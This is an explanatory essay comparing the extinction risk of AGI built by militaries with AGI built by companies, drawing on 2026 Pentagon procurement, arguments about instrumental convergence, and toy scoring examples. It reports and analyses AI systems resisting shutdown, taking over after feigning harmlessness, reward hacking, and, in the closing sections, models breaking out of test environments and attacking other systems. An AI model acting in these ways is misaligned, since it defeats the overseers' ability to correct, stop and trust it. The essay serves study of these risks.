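# Military development of AGI and the risk of human extinction

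## Military and commercial development of AGI: what is being compared

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to build it, and governments have begun to plan for it as a national defence issue. Researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, worry that AGI or something more capable could escape human control and cause human extinction. Their analysis has mostly assumed that a company would build it. If an armed force or an intelligence service built AGI for its own purposes, the danger might be larger, smaller or about the same.

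People who expect military development of AGI to carry a larger risk of human extinction than commercial development point mainly to what a military would train its systems to do to an enemy, to secrecy, and to haste under the threat of war. Those who expect a smaller risk point to how seriously armed forces treat the control of their weapons. Comparing these views requires care with the term "military AI", because people use it for everything from a drone's camera software to a system that could outthink its makers.

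### Terms

The phrase "nearly all intellectual work" covers writing software, designing experiments, drafting contracts and planning a campaign, but not physical skill. A system could outdo the best programmers and still handle a long negotiation badly, and researchers have no agreed test for when a system counts as AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual work. The term usually refers to something hypothetical, though AI companies define it in slightly different ways, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for extinction risk because people can hope to oversee a machine about as clever as themselves by checking its work, but they may not understand the work of a far cleverer one. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief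 AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers shape a modern model's goals through training rather than writing them out. They repeatedly adjust the model so that behaviour they score highly becomes more common, and it can end up pursuing something that merely coincided with high scores. For example, a system trained to reduce the number of open security alerts on a network might learn to delete the alerts.

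Misalignment differs from misuse, but the two are easy to confuse in a military setting. A weapon that kills the people its owner meant to kill is not misaligned, however terrible the result, because it is doing what its developers intended. Extinction through misuse would require someone who wanted it or who gave an order without understanding its consequences, while a misaligned system could cause extinction without either.

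Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. A misaligned system that its operators can still switch off is a faulty product, perhaps a very harmful one. The fear of extinction mostly concerns a system that has the wrong goals and that nobody can shut down. People might lose control in a single event, for instance if a system copied itself onto machines its owners did not know about. They might also lose it slowly, as an army or a whole economy came to depend on a system so much that nobody dared turn it off.

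An extinction-level outcome is the death of all humans, or of so many that recovery is unlikely. A war that killed several hundred million people would be the worst in history but would not meet this definition, and neither would a lasting dictatorship maintained with AI. Both are good reasons to fear military use of AI, but they are separate from the risk of extinction.

### The question as a counterfactual

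Imagine two worlds in which AGI arrives in the same year, with the same abilities, out of the same kind of computers and training methods. In one of them a company built it to sell. In the other a defence ministry built or commissioned it, to protect its own country and defeat that country's enemies. How far apart are the two worlds in their chance of extinction? Written out:

difference = P(extinction | military developer) − P(extinction | commercial developer)

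P stands for probability, and the technology and date are the same in both terms. A positive difference means that military development is more dangerous than commercial development.

The extinction risk from military AGI has to be compared with the risk from commercial AGI to show how much the choice of developer matters. Suppose, for illustration, that military AGI carried a 10 percent chance of extinction. If commercial AGI carried 9 percent, military development would add only one percentage point, and nearly all the danger would come from building AGI at all. If the commercial figure were 2 percent, the choice of a military developer would account for most of the risk. If it were 12 percent, military development would reduce the risk by two percentage points.

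The claim that military AI is dangerous does not answer the question, because it addresses only one side of the comparison. It is also usually about what armed forces do with the AI they have now, rather than about AGI. An October 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. Those the auditors looked at included automatic target recognition. The best known use is Maven, a project dating from 2017 that finds and labels objects in imagery and video. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had within weeks helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

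The comparison is about how military and commercial developers build AGI: what they train the system to do, who oversees them, how long they test it, and whether they can stop. Software that helps to choose 13,000 targets raises legitimate questions about how often it errs and who is responsible for the deaths. But a program that labels vehicles in drone footage could not cause human extinction, and its record is evidence about how AI is used after it has been built.

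The comparison should hold the date of AGI fixed at first and add the effects of a change in date afterwards. These effects are real and could be among the largest that military development has. State money might bring AGI forward by years, or state procurement might delay it, giving safety researchers less or more time to prepare. But a project that is dangerous because it finishes early needs different remedies from one that is dangerous because of who runs it, and an estimate that combines the two from the start can't be used to separate them. Haste still matters with the date fixed, because developers who fear a rival may spend the time they have on making the system stronger and skimp on testing it.

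A military project might not replace the commercial ones. Unless the government closed or absorbed the companies, it would be adding a developer, and the world would face the risks from both. The subtraction above covers only the case where the military builds the same AGI in place of a company. Someone who opposes a military project because it would add a competitor is objecting to the number of developers, and that objection would also apply to another company.

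The comparison also has to be based on how each kind of developer would typically behave under the pressures it would probably face. Comparing a disciplined military laboratory with a careless start-up would make military development look safer, while comparing a panicked wartime ministry with the most cautious company would make it look more dangerous.

### From selling a model to running a secret project

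Development of AGI is military when a defence or intelligence body funds, directs or runs it for its own purposes. Several arrangements fall between a company with no military customers and a closed weapons laboratory, and they differ in who decides what the system learns to do.

| Arrangement | Who sets the training goals | Who can examine the result |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a general model to a defence ministry | The company, for its whole market | Customers and outside researchers, as well as the ministry |
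| A company trains a special version for the ministry | The company for the underlying model, the ministry for the adaptation | The public for the underlying model; the company and the ministry for the special version |
| The state funds and directs a company | The state, working with the company's engineers | Whoever the contract allows |
| The state runs a secret project | The state | Staff with security clearance |

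Developers lower in the table have fewer customers to satisfy. A company that sells to the public loses business if its model deceives or harms ordinary customers. A company working under state direction has one client that matters, and a secret project has no customers. But some commercial pressures also weaken lower in the table, so developers there are not necessarily more dangerous. A state laboratory, for example, does not need to release a product before the next funding round.

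Evidence about one arrangement may therefore not apply to another. Most of what people fear from military AGI, above all secrecy and training against an enemy, applies to the arrangements in the lower half. Very little of it applies to a ministry that buys licences for an AI office assistant.

The best-known proposal for the lower half of the table came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress set up an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the original as classified, led by the military and devoted to a single use, so a faithful copy would belong in the last row. A looser version, in which the government paid and steered existing companies,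 would belong one row up. Chessen and Martell (Martell was the Pentagon's first chief AI officer) would prefer a public, civilian-led programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings, partly because they expect a secret one to provoke a militarised race with China.

According to their article, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 percent of US national income a year, which today would be about $100 billion. Stanley told Congress that leading AI companies raised more than $120 billion in 2025, and that private spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion. A new Manhattan Project at the same share of national income would therefore cost less than AI companies raise in a year. Private investors are paying for AGI, which they would never have done for an atomic bomb. A state that wanted to build AGI separately would have to compete with AI companies for chips, electricity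 and staff.

### Two hard cases

The definition of military development needs testing on arrangements that look military from one side and civilian from the other.

Until early 2026, the only AI platform that the Pentagon allowed on its classified network was Claude, a general-purpose commercial model made by Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026), the military combined Claude with the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, and used them to sift intelligence during the war with Iran. The *Examiner* cites a *Washington Post* report that the systems suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations.

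Although this use was clearly military, the development was commercial. Anthropic trained Claude as a general product for businesses and the public, and the Pentagon came to it as a customer. The two later fell out over the limits Anthropic wanted on the use of its model in warfare, and in March 2026 the Pentagon listed the company as a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously kept for foreign firms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October. If the Pentagon had directed Claude's development, it would have changed the model. Instead, it used its considerable power as a very large customer to punish the developer and prepare to take its business elsewhere.

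The answer changes if the ministry pays for further training. Developers usually start with a long, expensive training stage that gives a model general abilities, then use shorter stages to shape its behaviour and specific skills. If a defence ministry funds a late stage, using secret data and for its own purposes, that stage is military development even if everything before it was commercial. The late stages may matter more for the risk of extinction than their cost suggests, because they do much to determine the system's goals.

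The Genesis Mission is a civilian programme with defence users. President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start it in November 2025 as a national effort to speed up science with AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order calls for a platform on which AI systems help to run experiments and learn from the results, using government supercomputers and data. The programme brings together the department's 17 national laboratories. CDO Magazine's *Trump Signs New EO to Harness AI for Science and Engineering* (2025) reports that the platform is called the American Science and Security Platform.

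The word "security" reflects the programme's military connections. The Department of Energy looks after the country's nuclear warheads as well as its particle accelerators, and Stanley described the Pentagon's own computing projects as aligned with Genesis and with the intelligence agencies. But the department's stated purpose for Genesis is scientific discovery, and its recent awards fit that purpose. Giella mentions projects on chemical separation and on reasoning about what lies underground. On this evidence, Genesis is neither military development nor, so far, development of AGI. If the Pentagon or the warhead programme paid for a general model on the same machines for its own purposes, that model would count as military development of AGI, but the rest of Genesis would not.

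Genesis also shows that the categories "military" and "commercial" omit government projects to build AI for civilian purposes, which Chessen and Martell want. Such a project would resemble military development in its public money and security rules, but like commercial development it would have no enemy to train against. Evidence about how states behave therefore does not always apply to militaries.

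### Who builds and who buys in late 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. They are the closest thing to AGI on sale, so their developers are the most likely to build AGI. In late 2026, companies build these models and sell them to armed forces.

In the United States, large purchases began in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each worth up to $200 million. Together the contracts are worth at most $800 million, less than one percent of what Stanley says the leading companies raised that year. A customer of that size can ask for adaptations but has little influence over what kind of AGI a company builds.

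The buying has since spread through the department. It opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and by the following May Stanley counted more than 1.2 million users. That same month, the *Examiner* reported, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, explained the number of companies by saying it would be irresponsible to rely on any one partner. Official policy favours further adoption. A January 2026 strategy puts speed of adoption first, and in a June memorandum the president told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers.

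At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* presents the versions offered there, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, as tailored to military users. That could mean anything from running a company's ordinary model on secure servers under different usage rules to training the model further on military material, which changes the model itself. Only further training of this kind would count as military development, and the product names do not show whether it took place.

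Stanley's statement to Congress is the clearest public account of whether the Pentagon intends to train its own frontier models, and it supports both answers. He said American economic history teaches that the department should use commercial innovation, not compete with it. But he also set out a plan for three tiers of government computing. The smallest units would be portable, drawing up to one megawatt, for use near the fighting. Regional centres of ten megawatts or more would adapt models to local needs, such as recognising military equipment seen in the Pacific or dialects heard in intercepted Middle Eastern communications. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would sit next to their own power plants on military bases, and the department could use them to train the "largest, most complex" models on classified data.

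Those national centres would give the Pentagon the means to move to the bottom of the table. In May 2026 they were still a plan, and Stanley named no frontier model that the department had trained itself. The Pentagon's other announcements about its suppliers do not suggest one either, since an organisation with its own frontier model would have had less reason to seek eight partners after losing Anthropic. This evidence cannot rule out a secret military AGI project, which would not appear in an unclassified statement to a subcommittee. The safest reading is that the known arrangements are purchases and adaptations, with an announced ambition to do more.

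### "Super Intelligence" and the Pentagon's planning for AGI

A change of vocabulary makes the American position look more dramatic than it is. On 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), the White House presented an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 13 November, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley, who remained its head, said the office would "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*).

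The order borrows its definition of Super Intelligence from an existing statute on artificial intelligence, Giella explains, and that statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans. The definition includes a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes, so the order is not an announcement that the US military is building machines far cleverer than people, which is what the word usually means. The new name does not reflect a technical milestone or change any regulations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, and Stanley said the office's programmes would continue uninterrupted. A federal Super Intelligence Force, which has Michael among its four leaders, has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four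 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The order is part of the NDAA, the annual act that authorises defence spending, and its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, with the deputy heads of the armed services as members. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecast which technologies might lead there, study what adversaries are doing, and work out how people could override such systems. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, with a public version, and the committee expires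 at the end of 2027.

The duties Congress gave the committee cover evaluating, adopting and governing advanced systems, and the infrastructure needed to deploy them, but not building such a system. These are the duties of an organisation that expects to receive AGI from somebody else. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. An earlier bill, which Mike Rounds introduced in the US Senate (2025), included the term AGI in the committee's title, but the final act removed it.

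It is hard to tell how much planning is going on. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met, though the law does not oblige the department to announce either. They also note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and, with quarterly meetings, might meet only three or four times before its report is due. At least one senator was pressing for more. In March, Jim Banks wrote to the secretary of defence about the committee's importance for competition with China (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

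### China

Much less is public about AI development in China than in the United States, and much of the information in English comes from American officials who have budgets to defend. Stanley told Congress that, by experts' estimates, the Chinese state had put $150 billion to $300 billion into the energy and computing behind AI over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal spending. Chessen and Martell add that China plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. If these figures are roughly right, the Chinese government could supply a very large AI project, but they do not show who would run it or for what purpose.

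Basumallik and colleagues mention that the 2025 American defence act bans government use of certain foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of copying American frontier models on an industrial scale through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The *Examiner* reported the accusation and also cited a *New York Times* account of alarm in the Pentagon over Chinese autonomous drones. A drone programme is military development of AI, but it is a long way from AGI, and either a company or an army might copy a rival's model.

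None of this is evidence that the Chinese military is training a frontier model, but it doesn't rule that out. Congress also seems to have been unsure whether adversaries were pursuing AGI, since one of the steering committee's tasks is to assess "any pursuit or development" of it by them.

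## Indifferent systems and hostile systems

A military developer might make AGI more dangerous by giving it worse goals than a company would. For example, a machine trained for war might end up wanting people dead. But many researchers who worry about extinction think an AI could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead. If they are right, a commercial system could be nearly as dangerous as a military one.

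An indifferent system is one whose goals give human survival no weight. One example is an AI that runs chemical plants and has no goal except output. If fumes from one plant killed a town, the deaths themselves would not affect its score, though the loss of the workers might.

A hostile system is one whose goals count human deaths as a gain. It may be hostile to everyone or only to an enemy, such as a rival state's army or population. A system hostile only to an enemy might be indifferent to everyone else or might value their lives.

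A system that kills on orders need not be indifferent or hostile. Its goal is to obey its commanders, so deaths count as a success only while the order stands. An obedient system and one hostile to the enemy could look identical until the commanders called off an attack. The obedient system would then stop, while the hostile one would still have a reason to continue, and perhaps a reason to keep the new order from arriving.

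Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists AI that is not aligned with human values separately from AI aligned with a malevolent organisation, and describes the latter as a universal weapon. The danger with an obedient system is misuse, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) doubts that anyone could be trusted with the power they would gain by controlling AGI.

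### Why indifference might be enough

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses behind the argument that indifference is enough for extinction. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever system need not be a kind one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as acquiring resources, serve so many goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The argument then has three premises:

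1. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and if nobody interferes.
2. People use resources that the system could use, and their bodies contain some too.
3. People might interfere, by switching the system off or by building a rival.

A system able to remove people would therefore gain by doing so. If it is indifferent, nothing in its goals counts against it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the part of the first premise about interference. A system pursuing any goal that takes time will achieve less of it if it is shut down early, so the argument doesn't depend on the system disliking people. The argument establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown, but the paper concedes that it doesn't predict what the system will do.

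The main objection to the premise starts from that gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will seek it, and that they will seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last is enough for catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught.

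Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares the options an agent keeps open with the options it loses. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in one of three states: shut down, in room 1 or in room 2. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six different orders. In four of them the highest reward goes to a room, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying switched on.

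Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a sealed network of, say, ten harmless states, in all of which the agent counts sheep. The agent now has twelve possible end states, ten of them in Dreamland, so the same counting method implies that most agents should enter Dreamland and never leave. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the ten states are practically the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the theorem provides little evidence about whether real systems would resist shutdown.

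Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to reach a milder conclusion. Even agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve their present desires, but these are only biases. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the idea of an AI with one overriding goal, since the texts used for training contain many different human values.

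Several of these objections assume the system has another value that competes with power, such as the scruples Thorstad describes or a state's mild concern for foreigners. A strictly indifferent system has no such concern for people. So the objections are at least partly about whether AGI would be indifferent, which could depend on who trains it and for what purpose.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that a superintelligence would take any useful resources that people use or are made of. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points to the energy stored in living things and to the sun. If an AI enclosed the sun to capture its energy, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI had no use for human bodies.

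Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would get between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, because the rest of the universe is so much larger than the Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. If an AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a very weak preference for human survival could save us.

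Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that people do not get things just because someone else could easily give them. For example, Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, would not send a stranger $77, about half a billionth of it. Offering a trade would not necessarily help, because Arnault would not pay $77 for a biscuit he could buy for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that an AI with preferences unrelated to people would not keep people alive to satisfy them. For example, an AI that preferred symmetry could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical.

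A strictly indifferent AI would still be fatal on Christiano's figures, because sparing humanity would use a billionth of its resources and it would have no reason to give up even that. The two sides disagree about whether any real AI would be exactly indifferent. Christiano thinks preferences form messily enough that an AI might well feel slight goodwill or ill will towards the civilisation that made it. This makes the choice of developer more important, because a slight dislike of people left over from military training could decide whether humanity survives as easily as a slight kindness could.

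Soares supports the third premise by pointing out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that removing them may be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that a very powerful AI could guard against people with negligible effort. A weaker AI might find that killing most people is the easiest way to win a conflict, and Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

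Even an AI with a motive to kill everyone would need the means. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer reports that detonating all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that a pathogen with 99.99 percent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. But Vermeer argues that none of this could happen by accident, and that the AI would need to have extinction as an objective.

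If that is right, hostility matters much more than the indifference argument suggests. But an indifferent system could pursue extinction as a means to something else, as in the third premise. Vermeer's three threats also leave out industrial expansion on a scale that boils the oceans. Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI at about 25 percent, and attributes 15 points of that to such expansion, 5 to the takeover itself and 4 to an active wish to kill people.

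These are rough guesses, but they help show where a military origin could matter. If it tripled the last figure, the total would rise by only 8 percentage points. A military origin could do more harm by removing the slight concern for people that would otherwise restrain the expansion. Redwood thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from their own preferences or from bargains with others. One reader who replied put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

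### A toy example

Suppose a system scores possible plans and picks the one with the most points. Plan A earns 100 points on the system's main task and harms nobody. Plan B earns 110 but kills everyone, perhaps because it covers all farmland with solar panels. An indifferent system picks B because it scores ten points higher. A hostile system that adds 20 points for killing everyone also picks B, so its hostility doesn't change the choice.

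If B scores only 90 because killing everyone takes effort, the indifferent system picks A. The hostile system adds 20 to B, for a total of 110, and still picks B. Hostility therefore matters only when killing has a downside for the system, and only if that downside is small enough. If B scored 70, even the hostile system would pick A.

A defence ministry would presumably want a more selective system. Suppose B scores 110 again, and a new plan, C, scores 100 and kills only the enemy. The developers try to teach the system to add 20 points for the enemy's death and another 20 for the survival of everyone else. If this works, A totals 120, B totals 130 and C totals 140, so the system picks C. This is an atrocity, but not extinction unless the enemy makes up nearly all of humanity.

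Without the points for everyone else's survival, A scores 100 and C scores 120, while B still scores 130, so the system picks B. The danger is that the system learns the part of its goal that involves killing but not the part that involves protecting everyone else.

With these scores an indifferent system would have picked B as well, so the lethal half has not yet made anything worse. It does so when killing is costly and sparing bystanders costs more still. Let B score 90 and C score 85, because telling enemies from everyone else is hard work:

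| What the system values besides its task | Choice when A = 100, B = 110, C = 100 | Choice when A = 100, B = 90, C = 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (indifferent) | B, with 110 | A, with 100 |
| Everyone's death | B, with 130 | B, with 110 |
| The enemy's death and everyone else's survival | C, with 140 | C, with 125 |
| The enemy's death only | B, with 130 | B, with 110 |

In the right-hand column, an indifferent system leaves everyone alive, while a system with only the lethal half of a military goal kills everyone. This is the clearest case in which military development would add to the risk of extinction. How often it would arise depends on how reliably training teaches the protective half of the goal. Experiments with harmful training data are somewhat relevant to this question.

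The example simplifies a great deal. A real system may have no single score, and its values may shift with the situation. Commercial developers can also fail to teach a system concern for people, but that failure would more likely produce a system in the first row of the table than one in the last.

### AI made dangerous on purpose

So far the hostility has come from a failure of training. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, was more worried about people who build dangerous AI deliberately. The taxonomy sorts the ways AI could become dangerous by cause and by whether the problem arises before or after deployment:

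| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Developers build a cyber weapon | Hackers alter the goals of a safe system |
| By mistake | A design error leaves the system with the wrong goals | The system misunderstands a command |
| Environment | People receive a complete but unfriendly AI in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system acts harmless for years, then takes over |

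Yampolskiy considers AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can deliberately include every other kind of fault. He names robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons as the main type of purposely dangerous AI because, he says, militaries funded most AI researchers. That explanation no longer fits frontier AI, which private investors largely fund. Purposely dangerous AI also includes weapons whose owners do not want to kill everyone, such as a drone that kills the soldiers its owner selects.

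*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create malevolent AI. Armed forces seeking dominance come first, followed by governments and corporations, and later entries include doomsday cults and people who want to commit suicide by AI. However, almost nobody wants everyone dead. The few who do, such as doomsday cultists, are unlikely to have a frontier laboratory, while a defence ministry has a population to protect. A ministry might still build a system able to kill everyone as a deterrent, like the Doomsday Machine imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, hoping never to use it.

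The reply works well for an AI that is deliberately hostile to everyone, but less well for one that is hostile only to an enemy. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI programmed to kill "enemies" might kill everybody if the group it recognised as non-enemies disappeared. They also imagine a world divided into two camps, each with an AI whose goal is to kill everyone in the other. Neither camp wants extinction, but together the two systems have the same goal as one AI built to kill all humans. Real wars have neutral countries, which the paper partly acknowledges by calling the actual world more complex, so the two systems' targets would usually not include everyone.

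Hostility could also come from a small error in a benevolent goal. In Yampolskiy's example, somebody flips a plus sign to a minus in a system designed to cure cancer, which then tries to maximise the number of cases. The same flip would turn a reward of 20 points for human survival into a reward of 20 points for human death. A company that trained its AI to care strongly about people could make this error too, so the danger is not specific to the military.

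### How much risk a military origin could add

Someone who already puts the chance of extinction from commercial AGI at 95 percent can add at most 5 percentage points for a military origin. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold a view of this kind. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that the danger would come from an AI pursuing something strange and pointless, with our extinction as a side effect, rather than from evil or foolish requests by its creators. On that view, military requests are hardly more dangerous than commercial ones.

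People with very low estimates of extinction risk could raise them a lot for military systems, but they usually have less reason to. Vermeer mentions that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. Someone near the bottom of that range may think AGI could not escape control, or could not kill everyone if it did, and both reasons would also apply to a military system.

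Suppose, purely for illustration, that a military origin doubles the odds of extinction, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

| Extinction risk from commercial AGI | Risk from military AGI | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

An AGI's origin therefore matters most to people with middling estimates of the risk. The pessimist in the last row might still care about it, because the chance of survival falls by almost half, from 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

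### Military power as a goal of any advanced AI

The gap between military and commercial AGI would also narrow if commercial systems became military ones by themselves, as Turchin and Denkenberger argue they would. On their account, any self-improving AI that aims at its own long-term existence, or has goals covering the whole Earth, would need power over its rivals, including owners who might switch it off, nation-states, other teams of developers and other AIs. Even a benevolent system would have to defeat these rivals, and might sacrifice some people if its success were in doubt.

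Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly, which makes the claim easier to accept. Their definition covers any instrument that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation, so an AI might take a step towards militarisation by hacking a rival laboratory. The argument has the same weakness as the first premise about indifference, because an AI that would benefit from power might not do everything it could to get it. The argument also depends on the AI having rivals of similar strength. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology could take over the world without killing anyone.

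A system can also seek weapons without counting deaths as a gain. In the toy example, a rival would change how well each plan scored on the main task, but would not add 20 points for anybody's death. A commercial AGI that valued human survival could still choose a less effective plan to avoid killing people. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that this restraint would gradually weaken as the system kept preparing for the next war, much as the Soviet Union diverted resources to its armed forces from the workers it was supposed to serve.

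They still think an AI's origin matters. They expect projects run by armed forces, or by people with similar aims, to have an early advantage, because an AI that helps its owners gain power does not have to fight them first. They also expect a superintelligence built for defence to improve itself faster than others and to have a "distorted value system".

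## How commercial developers handle the risk

How carefully companies develop AI is the baseline for judging a military developer, and a good deal of evidence about it emerged in 2026. Models from at least three companies broke into real computer systems during tests, and outside evaluators reviewed one company's own account of the dangers its models posed. Most of the detail concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which may not be typical.

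### Pressures for and against care

To keep their customers, companies add safeguards to their products, such as standing instructions and filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models' tendency to break into infrastructure during one hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But customers see only the finished product, and in the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins described below, the models were running in tests with those safeguards reduced or switched off. This is a serious gap for extinction risk, because the most capable system in the world will exist inside a laboratory before any customer uses it.

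Liability is a weaker pressure. A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but Congress has not passed it. Because nobody could sue after an extinction, liability can only discourage the smaller accidents that might come first.

Many companies also publish a safety framework, a document that commits them to certain precautions once their models reach certain abilities. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that Anthropic scaled back core safety commitments in February 2026, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The updates did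 not necessarily weaken the thresholds, but Anthropic did not need outside approval to make them.

The opposing pressures are mostly financial. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to its November securities filing. A company with commitments that large has to keep selling better models, and its investors can compare it with rivals every few weeks.

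Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems that haste caused in the company's own model training. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards, flaws in some tasks let the model collect the reward without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. By the spring, Anthropic's staff were producing practice tasks faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair.

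To find out how much harm flawed training tasks could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, and gave advice on building bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model did nothing as bad before this training. A commercial developer with no enemy in mind can therefore produce a dangerous system by being careless about its training tasks.

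Anthropic also slowed its work when no law required it to. In February it discarded three days of training on a new model after seeing signs of reward hacking, and later it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

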